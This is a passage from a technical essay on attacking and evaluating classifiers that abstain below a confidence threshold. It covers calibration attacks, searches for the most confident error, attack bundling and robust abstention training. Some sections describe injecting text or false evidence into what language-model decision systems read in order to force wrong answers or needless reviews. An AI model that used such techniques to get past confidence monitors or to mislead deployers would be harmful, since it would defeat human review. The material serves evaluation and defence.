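| Defence and date | Ordinary pictures | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato, DeepMind, December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95 |
| Google Brain, undefended, trained on ImageNet, September 2018 | 100 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4 |
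| Google Brain, trained on contest pictures, October 2018 | 98.8 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8 |

DeepMind's entry also scored 100% on a further test with common kinds of image damage. These are large improvements, but the warm-up was a much weaker test than the contest. Brown and colleagues showed this with a deliberately "uninteresting" defence that adds random noise to each picture and reports a score of exactly 1 for the top label and 0 for the other. It completely stopped both small-change attacks. The noise kept moving the boundary that the boundary attack tries to follow, and the rounded scores gave SPSA no gradient to estimate. An attacker with the code could delete the rounding and compute gradients from the original logits. A perfect score in the warm-up couldn't rule out that DeepMind's defence relied on a similar trick, though nothing suggests that it did.

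In April 2020, the organisers added a note to the repository saying that DeepMind had claimed its entry solved the warm-up, and that they were checking the claim with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. The repository later moved to the account of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. A copy of its front page from October 2024, in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, still has the note and describes the contest as a future event. Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a record updated in December 2025, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020.

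The main contest therefore almost certainly never opened, although the organisers don't seem to have announced that they cancelled it. Nobody knows whether DeepMind's classifier, or any other, would have lasted 90 days against attackers who could submit any picture.

### Low confidence and forced reviews

For the image-sharing site, these are the main attack results that resemble a confident error but don't meet the win condition:

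| What happens | Does the attacker win the game? | Cost to the site |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibited picture gets "permitted" at 0.62 | no | one review, plus the risk that the reviewer errs |
| A permitted picture gets "permitted" at 0.55 | no | one needless review |
| The confidence of a correct "permitted" rises from 0.92 to 0.99 | no | none |
| Random static gets "permitted" at 0.99 | no | usually none |

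A low-confidence error costs the site much less than a confident one if the reviewers are good. Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a missed prohibited picture costs 50, and reviewers wrongly approve 10% of the prohibited pictures they see. Sending a prohibited picture to review then costs an average of 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6 units, far less than 50. However, the picture's owner gains a 10% chance of publication if the site would otherwise have removed it. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in businesses, makes the general point that an abstention rate doesn't measure what happens to the cases a system hands over.

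Forcing a system to abstain can also be an attacker's main aim. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine repairs. When a sensor reading implies something physically impossible, such as a worn part gaining extra life, the monitor passes the case to a person. The paper focuses mainly on attackers who change the repair decision, but it adds forced abstention as a second goal because an attacker who can't change the decision may still stop the agent from doing useful work.

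The operator can choose what share of ordinary readings this monitor escalates on average. With a target of 5%, it escalated 2.7% in tests. The guarantee holds only if nobody has tampered with the readings, so it doesn't limit how many reviews an attacker can cause. Likewise, the image site's 92% coverage figure applies only to ordinary uploads.

Attackers can also prepare forced abstentions before a model's release. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes work by Lorenz and colleagues in which poisoned training data make a model fall back on human help for many inputs. An attacker who only has access to a classifier after its publication can't poison its training data, but can alter its inputs instead.

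A deployer who fears a flood of reviews might consider giving up abstention. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) analyses a game between a classifier's owner and someone who changes their input in response to the owner's rules. If the owner chooses optimally when to abstain, having the option never leaves them worse off, however large the penalty for each abstention, because they can always choose never to use it. This guarantee doesn't cover a site that set its threshold using ordinary uploads and left it there, because the best threshold may be different once attackers respond.

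### Calibration attacks

Papernot and colleagues listed confidence reduction as an attacker's goal in 2015, but *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, reported that the literature had not explored it. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes attacks meant only to change confidence. The attacker alters a picture within a norm ball without changing the classifier's label. An underconfidence attack minimizes the top label's lead over the runner-up, and an overconfidence attack pushes the top label's score towards 1. Two further attacks combine these methods. One lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, while the other gives each picture a random confidence.

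The table gives average confidence before and after the attacks, which used only the classifiers' outputs. ResNet and the Vision Transformer are two common image classifier designs.

| Classifier and pictures | Accuracy | Before | Underconfidence attack | Overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.916 | 0.465 | 0.996 |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.882 | 0.404 | 0.974 |
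| ResNet, traffic signs | 97.2% | 0.980 | 0.591 | 0.998 |
| Vision Transformer, traffic signs | 94.7% | 0.922 | 0.498 | 0.976 |

Accuracy was the same after each attack, so a deployer who monitored only accuracy would not notice the attacks. Methods for detecting adversarial inputs also did worse. One detector correctly identified 98% of inputs in tests with a standard attack on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, but only 65.5% with the underconfidence attack and 50.5% with the overconfidence attack, which is hardly better than guessing.

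Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For ResNet on CIFAR-100, a ten-point reduction from about 0.9 took 8.5 queries on average, and a ten-point increase took 36.5. The softmax function probably explains much of this difference. With two labels, moving from 0.90 to 0.80 requires reducing the gap between their logits by 0.8, but moving from 0.90 to 0.99 requires increasing it by 2.4.

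An underconfidence attack on the image site would waste reviewers' time. Obadinma and colleagues suggest defending with compression scaling, which raises low confidence scores into a higher and narrower range. It was the strongest defence overall in their tests, but it would be risky for a site that kept its threshold at 0.9, because it could also raise the scores of wrong labels above that threshold.

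An overconfidence attack raises the classifier's score without changing its label. This does the site no harm when the label is correct, since the site takes the right action without a review. But the label may already be wrong. If the classifier labels a prohibited picture "permitted" with a score of 0.7, the attacker can fully meet the win condition by raising the score to 0.95.

For ResNet on CIFAR-100, the average confidence after the overconfidence attack was 0.996, so at most about 4.5% of the test pictures could have scored below 0.9. The classifier was wrong on 11.9% of the test pictures. It was therefore wrong with a confidence of 0.9 or higher on at least 7% of them, even though the attack never changed a label.

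Researchers have since extended these attacks to other kinds of model. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks to models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies attacks on the confidence that language models express in words.

### Confident labels for meaningless inputs

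Nguyen and colleagues produced static that a classifier labelled as a lion with near certainty. Papernot and colleagues call this a targeted attack without a source class, since the static belonged to no category. The static could not have won the bird-or-bicycle contest, because the judges would have rejected it as neither a bird nor a bicycle.

Whether a meaningless input does harm depends on what the labels mean. It does little harm if an app that names animals for zoo visitors labels static a lion, but a phone that unlocks for its owner's face must not unlock for a meaningless pattern. The phone's two labels are really "owner" and "anything else", so the pattern does have a true label, "anything else", and unlocking is a confident error.

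The image site's labels also cover every possible picture, because anything that doesn't break the rules is permitted. If the classifier labels static "permitted", it is right. If it labels static "prohibited" with a confidence of 0.99, it makes a confident error of the kind that costs B, though losing a picture of static will rarely matter to anyone. A deployer whose labels don't cover everything can extend the game by adding "none of these" as a possible true label. Any confident answer to a meaningless input would then count as a win for the attacker, unless the classifier can also answer "none of these".

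### Testing the "no confident errors" standard

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may avoid all confident errors only on unambiguous tasks. Birds and bicycles are easy to tell apart, but any panel of reviewers will disagree about which pictures break a rule against "degrading" pictures. No classifier can reliably predict a label on which people disagree. The contest avoided the problem by discarding every picture on which the judges disagreed. A moderation site can't do the same, because it has to publish or remove the disputed pictures.

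Requiring a unanimous panel also makes the attacker's chance of winning depend on the panel's size. If each judge independently has a 90% chance of calling a picture definitely prohibited, three judges will all agree on that 73% of the time, but ten will only 35% of the time. A larger panel therefore favours the defence. The extra judges help prevent false wins, but they also exclude pictures that most people would say the classifier got wrong.

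The standard also allows a classifier to abstain on everything unusual. In the contest, a classifier could abstain on every adversarial picture if it did well enough on ordinary ones. But attackers could also submit ordinary-looking photographs, so a defence that answered only familiar pictures would still need to recognise those pictures reliably and label every one correctly.

The larger problem is the burden on users. At 80% coverage, the image site would send 2,000 of every 10,000 ordinary uploads to reviewers, up from 800. The extra reviews might also fall mostly on people whose pictures were rare in the training data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* notes that earlier research has examined this risk to underrepresented groups.

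Theorists have studied stricter versions of the standard. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes El-Yaniv and Wiener's concept of a perfect selective classifier, which makes no errors and, subject to that, classifies as large a share of inputs as possible. It also considers a sequence of inputs chosen by an adversary, where the classifier must make no errors and keep the number of abstentions within a limit. The contest limited abstentions only on ordinary pictures, so an attacker could still force a winning defence to abstain often, leaving the deployer with many inputs to review.

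Even without an attacker, an imperfect classifier can avoid all errors only by abstaining on some inputs. Rabanser and Papernot give an upper bound on the accuracy it can achieve this way. If a classifier is right on a share a of all inputs and answers a share c of them (its coverage), its accuracy on those answers can reach 100% when c is no larger than a, but at most a/c when c is larger. A classifier that is right on 95% of ordinary pictures could in principle make no errors at 92% coverage, but only if it abstained on every picture it would get wrong. Real classifiers often don't achieve this.

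Finally, confidence is a score the model gives its own answer. A developer could divide every logit by 1,000, and the classifier would almost never reach 0.9 confidence, so it would almost never make a confident error. The contest's coverage rule would disqualify that classifier, but a developer who releases weights doesn't know each deployer's threshold or ordinary inputs. A claim that a released classifier makes no confident errors means little unless it states the threshold, the coverage at that threshold and the pictures used to measure it.

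Good calibration on ordinary inputs does not guarantee good calibration under attack. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that choose actions without reasoning first. When an attacker planted false evidence in what the models read, they were right 36.6% of the time, with an average confidence of 76%. Some wrong actions passed even the stricter of the test's confidence thresholds. A deployer who raised the threshold in response would send more ordinary cases to reviewers and could still let some errors through.

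## Measuring how often the attacker can win

A security game decides who wins for one submitted input at a time. To find out how often an attacker could win, an evaluator has to consider the best input the attacker could have submitted. For a source picture x with allowed set A(x), let m(x) be the highest confidence that any allowed version gives to a wrong label:

m(x) = max p_k(x′), over every x′ in A(x) and every label k ≠ y

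where y is the true label of x′. If the threshold τ is above 0.5, the attacker can win from x exactly when m(x) ≥ τ. The failure rate at τ is the share of source pictures for which this holds.

The evaluator therefore needs to find the most confident error, but many attack programs stop at the first error they find. Suppose such a program alters 100 prohibited pictures for the image-sharing site and ends each search as soon as "permitted" scores higher than "prohibited". Most searches will end with a confidence a little over 0.5, and the evaluator will conclude that a threshold of 0.9 catches nearly every attack. An attacker with the weights would keep altering the same pictures and might get many of them past 0.9.

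With three or more labels, an evaluator can also maximise the wrong quantity. The usual attack lowers the true label's score as far as it can. Suppose one altered picture scores 0.02 for the true label and 0.49 for each of two wrong ones, while another scores 0.08 for the true label and 0.91 and 0.01 for the wrong ones. The usual attack would select the first picture, which a site with a threshold of 0.9 would send to a reviewer. The attacker would win with the second, because one of its wrong labels scores above the threshold. With two labels this problem doesn't arise, because lowering one score raises the other by the same amount.

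### Searching for the most confident error

No evaluator can check every picture in a realistic allowed set. With white-box access, the standard substitute is projected gradient ascent, which works like this for a norm ball of size ε:

1. Start at x or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the highest wrong-label confidence.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises this confidence.
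4. Bring any value that has left the ball back to its edge. If a value began at 100 and ε is 8, then 111 becomes 108.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the picture with the highest confidence found along the way.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, one round of this is

x′ ← Π[x′ + η · sign(∇ max_{k≠y} p_k(x′))]

where η is the step size and Π is the correction in step 4. The search can get stuck at a picture that no small step improves, although a better one exists elsewhere in the ball. Evaluators reduce this risk by starting from several points. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, also accepted a step only if it raised the confidence, and otherwise tried smaller steps. They ran 1,000 steps from each of 11 starting points.

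Any search of this kind gives a lower bound on m(x). Finding a confident error proves that the attacker can win from that picture, but the attacker may still be able to win when the search fails.

### One search for every threshold

*Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models* (Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot, 2018) describes a way to test a classifier without knowing which confidence threshold a deployer will choose. The procedure, MaxConfidence, searches for the allowed input that gives each wrong label the most confidence, then keeps the most confident result. If the search is optimal, the procedure achieves the highest possible failure rate at every threshold above 0.5, according to CleverHans' *attacks module*, the documentation for a library of attacks.

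If any allowed input gives a wrong label a confidence of τ or more, then so does the input with the highest wrong-label confidence. An attacker working on a single picture can therefore ignore the threshold, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *New CleverHans Feature*. Knowing the threshold helps only an attacker with many pictures and limited computing power, who can stop working on each picture once its wrong-label confidence reaches τ.

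The guarantee fails when τ is below 0.5, because a wrong label can then reach the threshold without being the classifier's answer. Suppose τ is 0.35 and there are three labels. One altered picture scores 0.55 for the true label and 0.45 for a wrong one. Another scores 0.30 for the true label and 0.40 and 0.30 for the wrong ones. MaxConfidence keeps the first picture because its highest wrong-label score is larger, even though the classifier labels it correctly, and discards the second, with which the attacker would have won.

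Because a single search covers all the thresholds, the evaluator can plot them together on a success-fail curve. The vertical axis shows the success rate, the share of ordinary inputs that get the right label with a confidence of at least τ. The horizontal axis shows the failure rate on attacked inputs. Each threshold gives one point. For the image-sharing site, the points might be:

| Threshold | Success rate on ordinary uploads | Failure rate under attack |
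|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 70% | 22% |

A perfect classifier would sit in the top left corner, handling every ordinary upload correctly and making no confident errors. Raising the threshold moves the point down and to the left. A deployer can start from the highest rate of confident errors they could tolerate and read off the share of ordinary uploads the classifier would still handle correctly.

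The curve also shows confident errors that a developer has tried to hide by dividing every logit by 1,000. With two labels, the division changes the threshold at each point but not the curve itself.

### Taking the worst result for each picture

Evaluators usually run several attacks, and how they combine the results can matter as much as which attacks they run. Many papers report the error rate for each attack, or the highest of those rates. Goodfellow recommends attack bundling, which takes the worst result for each picture across the attacks, then averages these results over all the pictures.

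Goodfellow's example shows how much the highest error rate from any single attack can understate an attacker's success. Suppose there are 100 pictures and 100 attacks, and each attack fools the classifier on a different picture. Each attack has an error rate of only 1%, but an attacker who tries them all succeeds with every picture. Someone with a private copy of the classifier can test every attack on it and submit only the inputs that work. Bundling attacks this way is less realistic if the attacker learns the starting picture late and has little time.

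Stutz and colleagues compared single attack runs with all runs combined on photographs of house numbers, using seven attacks with 84 starts in total. Against their own defence, the best single run caused errors on 23.6% of pictures and the next best on 13.7%, but at least one run caused an error on 39.1%. Against conventional adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial inputs with their correct labels, one run caused errors on 52.1% and all runs combined on 56.0%. The large gain from combining runs against their own defence suggests that further runs would have found more errors.

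### Training a classifier to be unsure

Conventional adversarial training teaches the classifier to be confident everywhere in the norm ball. Stutz and colleagues suspected that this was why it generalised badly, since nothing tells the classifier how to extend high confidence to pictures outside the ball. In their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the classifier learns to become less sure as the change grows. The target for an altered picture mixes the correct label with an even spread over all K labels:

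target = λ × (correct label) + (1 − λ) × (1/K for every label), with λ = (1 − size of change/ε)^10

With ten labels, the target for the correct label is 1 when the picture is unaltered. The target falls to 0.41 at a tenth of the permitted change, and at half it is almost exactly 0.1, as it is for every other label. Stutz and colleagues hoped that the classifier's confidence would also stay low for changes larger than those permitted, so that a confidence threshold would catch attacks not used in training.

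They set the threshold to accept 99% of the ordinary pictures that the classifier labels correctly. This isn't the same as 99% coverage, because the 99% excludes pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The threshold was about 0.6 for the house numbers, much lower than the image-sharing site's 0.9. They applied the same rule to the conventional classifiers, so those could abstain too.

The table gives the percentage of accepted pictures that an attack could turn into accepted errors. Both kinds of training used only ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ₀ norm is the number of changes.

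| Permitted change | House numbers, conventional | House numbers, calibrated | CIFAR-10, conventional | CIFAR-10, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| ℓ₂, 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| ℓ₁, 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| ℓ₀, 10 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Anything within a 3-pixel border | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

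The calibrated classifier did better against nearly every unfamiliar attack. It gave no confident labels to pictures that began as random noise, while the conventional one could give confident labels to 75% of them on CIFAR-10 and 86% on house numbers. It was also more accurate on ordinary pictures, with an error rate on CIFAR-10 without abstention of 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for the conventional one. But it stops attacks by assigning low confidence to altered pictures, so reviewers would still have to spend time on them.

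### When a stronger attacker seems to do worse

Enlarging the allowed set cannot lower the attacker's best possible success rate, so if the measured rate falls, the search has missed successful attacks. Researchers call this a hardness inversion. The term also covers cases where an attack that uses the weights does worse than one that uses only the classifier's output labels, or where a thousand-step attack does worse than a one-step attack.

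Stutz and colleagues' results appear to include a case where the measured error is too low because the attack missed changes that would have worked. House-number and CIFAR-10 images both have 3,072 pixel values. Changing every value by 0.03 gives a change of ℓ₂ size 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.66, so the ℓ∞ ball of size 0.03 lies entirely inside the ℓ₂ ball of size 2. An attacker given the larger ball can still make every change in the smaller one, so the error should not fall. Yet the calibrated classifier's measured error fell from 39.1% to 29.0% on house numbers and from 68.4% to 52.2% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was given the larger ball.

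The true ℓ₂ rates must be at least about as high as the ℓ∞ ones. The conventional classifier's rates rose as expected, so part of the calibrated classifier's advantage in that row comes from a weaker search against it. A likely cause is the training, which leaves the calibrated classifier's confidence almost flat near the edge of the ball, so a gradient search makes little progress there.

Evaluators call it gradient masking when a defence obstructs gradients without removing the errors. To get around it, they use adaptive attacks, which they design for the particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. For example, an evaluator could delete the score-rounding from the "uninteresting" defence in the bird-or-bicycle warm-up. Anyone who downloads a released classifier can make the same kind of change to their own copy, so an evaluation without adaptive attacks tests the defence against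 a weaker attacker than the real one.

Standard attack suites are useful, but they can't replace this work. AutoAttack, the most common suite, combines four attacks. Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* that AutoAttack's developers used it to retest more than 50 defended classifiers and measured lower accuracy under attack for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. Talluri also describes a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

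An evaluator can test the attack as well as the classifier. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the classifier so that an adversarial input certainly exists, then checking whether the attack finds it. The evaluator starts with the hardest version of this test and makes it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If no version is easy enough, the attack is too weak for the evaluator to learn much about the classifier from it. The evaluator then tries random changes to the input on the same version of the test. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy to show that the attack is strong. An attack must pass this test to be trusted, but passing is not enough, since the original classifier's errors may be harder to find than the altered one's.

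### Recent work on robust abstention

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares adversarial training methods on classifiers that can abstain. The classifiers abstain when the entropy of their scores, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread, is too high. With two labels, this is equivalent to a confidence threshold.

Their main measure, AUGRC, is the percentage of inputs that a classifier both answers and gets wrong, averaged over every level of coverage from 0 to 100%, so lower is better. They found that methods that made classifiers harder to fool didn't reliably improve AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, one recent method raised accuracy, averaged over ordinary and attacked pictures, from 68.05% to 69.90%, but worsened AUGRC from 7.85 to 8.00. In one comparison, classifiers using three strong methods could answer only 18 to 26% of attacked pictures if at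 most 5% of their answers could be wrong.

Sournac and colleagues' method trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each label. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the total gives the scores. With two labels, evidence of 18 and 0 gives the first label a score of 19/20, or 0.95, while evidence of 1 and 0 gives it only 0.67. During training, an attack is used to search for the allowed change that most disturbs the evidence, and the network learns to keep its evidence steady under that change. The method's average accuracy was 71.84% and its AUGRC was 6.52, compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for the best earlier method.

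Sournac and colleagues tested the classifiers with AutoAttack and with gradient searches of 20 and 100 steps. These attacks are designed to make the label wrong, but not to maximise confidence in the wrong label. AutoAttack stops working on a picture once its label is wrong, even if the confidence is low. The attack used in training looks for the largest disturbance, which may lower confidence as easily as raise it. An attacker facing a threshold would look for errors with low entropy, so the published curves are probably too favourable. The new method may keep its lead under such an attack, but this is untested.

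The experiments also cast doubt on the value of the special training attack. Replacing it with an ordinary one improved AUGRC slightly, from 6.67 to 6.38, and barely changed average accuracy. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the evidence steady.

### Thresholds on seven decision models

Thresholds are now common in systems that make decisions about text. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven decision models, which read evidence and return a probability for each answer on a fixed list. The tasks included routing customer complaints and judging whether a password-like string in code was real. The researchers work at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company within Anaconda, so their employer has a commercial interest in showing that such systems are vulnerable.

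The attacker could add text to one field of the evidence but couldn't alter the original evidence, the question or the list of answers. The attack was black-box, meaning it used only the returned answers and probabilities, even though three of the models run on the user's own machine. Birur and colleagues tried to force every wrong answer on each of 240 records, which made 990 attacks per model. They counted only records that the model had answered correctly before the attack.

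They then examined which attacks a confidence threshold of 0.85 would catch. The last column below covers only the cases in which the model's original answer had a confidence of at least 0.85. It gives the share of those cases in which the attack produced its chosen wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.85.

| Models | Attacks that forced the chosen answer | Confident decisions that became confident errors |
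|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13, JEV 1.14, strands-2B, clef | 31.6–69.1% | 0.3–4.9% |
| decider-4b, gpt-6-luna | 78.9–88.2% | about one in five |
| GLiNER2.5 | 99.4% | nearly nine in ten |

Birur and colleagues say that the threshold works as intended on the four models in the top row. But they acknowledge that their search stopped once it confirmed the chosen answer and didn't try to raise its confidence. The search required only that the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to its nearest rival's exceed 0.20. With two possible answers, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 are enough. That probably helps explain why the median confidence of a forced answer was only 0.61 to 0.75 on the models where the threshold worked. The figures in the last column are lower bounds, and a longer search might raise the 0.3 to 4.9% considerably. An attacker with the weights of a downloadable model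 could also use its gradients to guide the search.

Failed attacks also did damage. Birur and colleagues report that these attacks pushed 66 to 91% of attacked confident decisions below 0.85, which sent them to review. These percentages are probably shares of the failed attacks only, because nearly nine in ten attacks on GLiNER2.5's confident decisions produced confident errors. Raising the threshold would stop more forced answers but send even more cases to reviewers.

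High confidence before the attack was a poor guide to safety on some models. The researchers sorted gpt-6-luna's decisions into four groups by how far the right answer led before the attack. From the narrowest lead to the widest, the attack succeeded on 89%, 88%, 92% and 84% of decisions. On JEV, the success rate fell from 62% to 21% as the lead widened. Updating JEV from 1.13 to 1.14 stopped 107 attacks but allowed 57 that had previously failed, so a deployer needs to repeat the evaluation after installing an update.

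### Why an average understates the risk

Suppose an evaluator finds that the attacker can win from 1% of source pictures. A troll who can try 300 unrelated pictures still has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.95, that at least one will work.

| Failure rate per source picture | Pictures needed for a 95% chance of a win |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Cutting the failure rate by a factor of ten makes the attacker do about ten times as much work, but an attacker with a private copy of the classifier can do that work unseen. The attack on Chrome's phishing filter took 10.7 minutes per page. At that rate, 2,995 attempts would take about 22 days on one machine, or about a day on 22 machines. The calculation assumes that the pictures succeed or fail independently. Three hundred frames from one video would give the attacker far fewer than 300 independent chances.

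An average over goals can mislead in the same way. The attack on JEV 1.14 forced 31.6% of the wrong answers that Birur and colleagues tried, which is the relevant rate for an attacker who needs a specific wrong answer. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can succeed more often, because the attack forced at least one on about 60% of the records that the model had answered correctly.

A classifier that resists ℓ∞ changes may still fail under ℓ₂ changes, and an attacker who isn't restricted to one norm will use whichever works. Talluri, an independent researcher, reports that when leading CIFAR-10 classifiers faced several kinds of change, their worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points below their average robustness.

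### Planting weak points

Evaluators can also create weak points on purpose and see how easily an attack exploits them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) borrows this idea from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records in the training data and test whether the trained model reveals them.

The canaries are training pictures with deliberately wrong labels. The auditor uses a reference model to choose pictures near a boundary between two labels, and gives each one the most likely wrong label according to that model. The auditor then trains the classifier, discards any canaries whose wrong labels the classifier didn't learn, and searches for a small change to each remaining canary that restores its original label.

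In one test on CIFAR-10, Jung and Szyller turned 1% of the training pictures into canaries and trained a classifier with conventional adversarial training. It learned the false label for 67.4% of the canaries. An ordinary attack with changes of up to 8/255 fooled the classifier on 36.8% of the normal pictures it had labelled correctly. The audit restored the original label on 91.1% of the learned canaries, and on 61.1% with changes half as large. Two other training methods gave similar accuracy under ordinary attack, but the audit's success rates on their canaries were 88.6% and 64.3%. The audit can therefore reveal differences that standard tests miss.

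The 91.1% rate applies to canaries and isn't a failure rate for real inputs. A successful attack on a canary makes the classifier replace a false label it learned in training with the right one, which doesn't meet the attacker's win condition. Such attacks may also be easy, because most similar training pictures carry the canary's original label. Jung and Szyller's tests with randomly chosen canaries support this explanation. For the training method with the 64.3% rate, the rate was 52.3% for random pictures with random false labels and 38.8% for ordinary attacks. Mislabelling alone would then account for about half of the gap between canaries and normal pictures.

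Planting canaries can also reduce the classifier's accuracy, which fell from 84.2% to 81.2% on ordinary pictures in the main test. A developer would probably audit a separate copy and release a classifier trained without canaries, so the audit would be better evidence about the training method than about the published weights.

### Current robust accuracy and its cost

Most published results give robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects this figure for 186 adversarially trained classifiers from a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The entries date from 2018 to 2024. The paper also compares these classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures with that of classifiers without adversarial training.

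| Pictures and permitted change | Average robust accuracy | Average ordinary accuracy | Points below the best ordinary classifier | Points below a similar network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 76.4% | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers often use stronger network designs. It is still approximate, because Bunzel had no figure for the same design for about half of the classifiers and used the figure for a related design instead.

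The most robust classifier under the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ rule correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones. Even against this classifier, an attacker limited to changes that are hard to see can cause an error on about one picture in four. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right, so choosing the robust one would mean 590 more mistakes per 10,000 unaltered pictures.

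Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If the ordinary classifier gets every attacked picture wrong, the robust classifier makes fewer errors overall only when attacks are more than about 7% of inputs. That is the threshold for preferring the robust classifier if all errors are equally harmful. If an error on an attacked picture does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, the threshold is much lower.

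Robust accuracy doesn't measure how often an attacker would beat a deployer's confidence threshold. It counts every wrong label as an error, including low-confidence ones that a reviewer would see. The remaining 24.72% would be an upper limit on confident errors in the ball if AutoAttack found every error there, but it doesn't. A troll who can post any prohibited picture also doesn't have to stay in the ball. To give deployers a usable figure, a developer would need to run an adaptive attack that maximises confidence, under the rules each deployer's attacker is likely to face, and publish the whole success-fail curve.

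## What can be guaranteed before the weights are published

A failed search for confident errors proves little, so a developer about to publish weights would prefer a theorem that also covers untried attacks. Several such theorems exist, but each depends on an assumption, such as a limit on the attacker's computing power or on how far an input can differ from a real picture. Some of these assumptions are hard to maintain after publication.

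### A published model and a private string

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025, revised October 2026), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss study a game in which the attacker may submit any input.

1. The defender trains a model f on labelled examples, writes a rule R that flags suspicious inputs, and draws a private string that R needs in order to run.
2. The defender publishes f and R but keeps the string.
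3. The attacker studies both and sends back a batch of inputs.
4. The defender labels every input with f and flags some of them with R.

The private string plays the part of a deployer's secret settings, except that the attacker knows exactly how the defender will use it.

An adversarial defence is a way of playing the defender's side so that f is rarely wrong on ordinary inputs and, for every attacker within a stated computing limit, at least one of two conditions holds:

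- robustness: the expected share of the attacker's inputs that f gets wrong is below a set bound; or
- distinguishability: R flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from ordinary ones.

A transferable attack is a single procedure for sending a batch of inputs without seeing any model. Every defender within a computing limit gets a large share of the batch wrong and flags it at almost the same rate as a batch of ordinary inputs. This requirement is much stronger than that of a transfer attack, which only has to carry over from one model to another.

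In a simple case, the defence is close to perfect. Suppose each input is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the true label is "yes" from an unknown cut-off upwards, say 437. The defender's largest example labelled "no" is 430 and the smallest labelled "yes" is 441. The published model answers "yes" from 431 upwards, so it is wrong about 431 to 436. The rule flags any number that could have either label, given the examples, so it flags 431 to 440. An attacker can find the model's errors, but the rule flags them all, along with only 1% of ordinary numbers. More computing power wouldn't help this attacker, and neither would seeing the defender's examples.

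Other tasks have no defence, and Gluch and colleagues build one from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Each ordinary input contains a visible bit and an encrypted copy of it, and the true label is the encrypted bit. A model that outputs the visible bit is always right on ordinary inputs. The attacker encrypts one random bit and displays another, so the two differ half the time. A defender who can't break the encryption can't tell these inputs from ordinary ones or guess their labels better than chance. Attaching an encrypted bit to the inputs of any other classification task makes that task vulnerable in the same way.

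### Every learnable task has a defence or an attack

These two tasks are artificial, but Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of the two, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. They measure computing by the size of a circuit, the number of logic gates it contains, which is roughly the number of elementary steps in a program. Take any size S, and suppose that a circuit of size √S/(4 log S) can learn the task. Ignoring logarithms and constants, at least one of these then exists:

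- a transferable attack of size S that beats every defender of size √S; or
- an adversarial defence of size S that withstands every attacker of size √S.

The stronger side therefore needs roughly the square of the weaker side's computing.

If a task has no transferable attack, then for each attack there is a defender that withstands it. But different attacks may call for different defenders, and an adversarial defence has to withstand every attack. The proof shows that such a defence exists by treating the contest as a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

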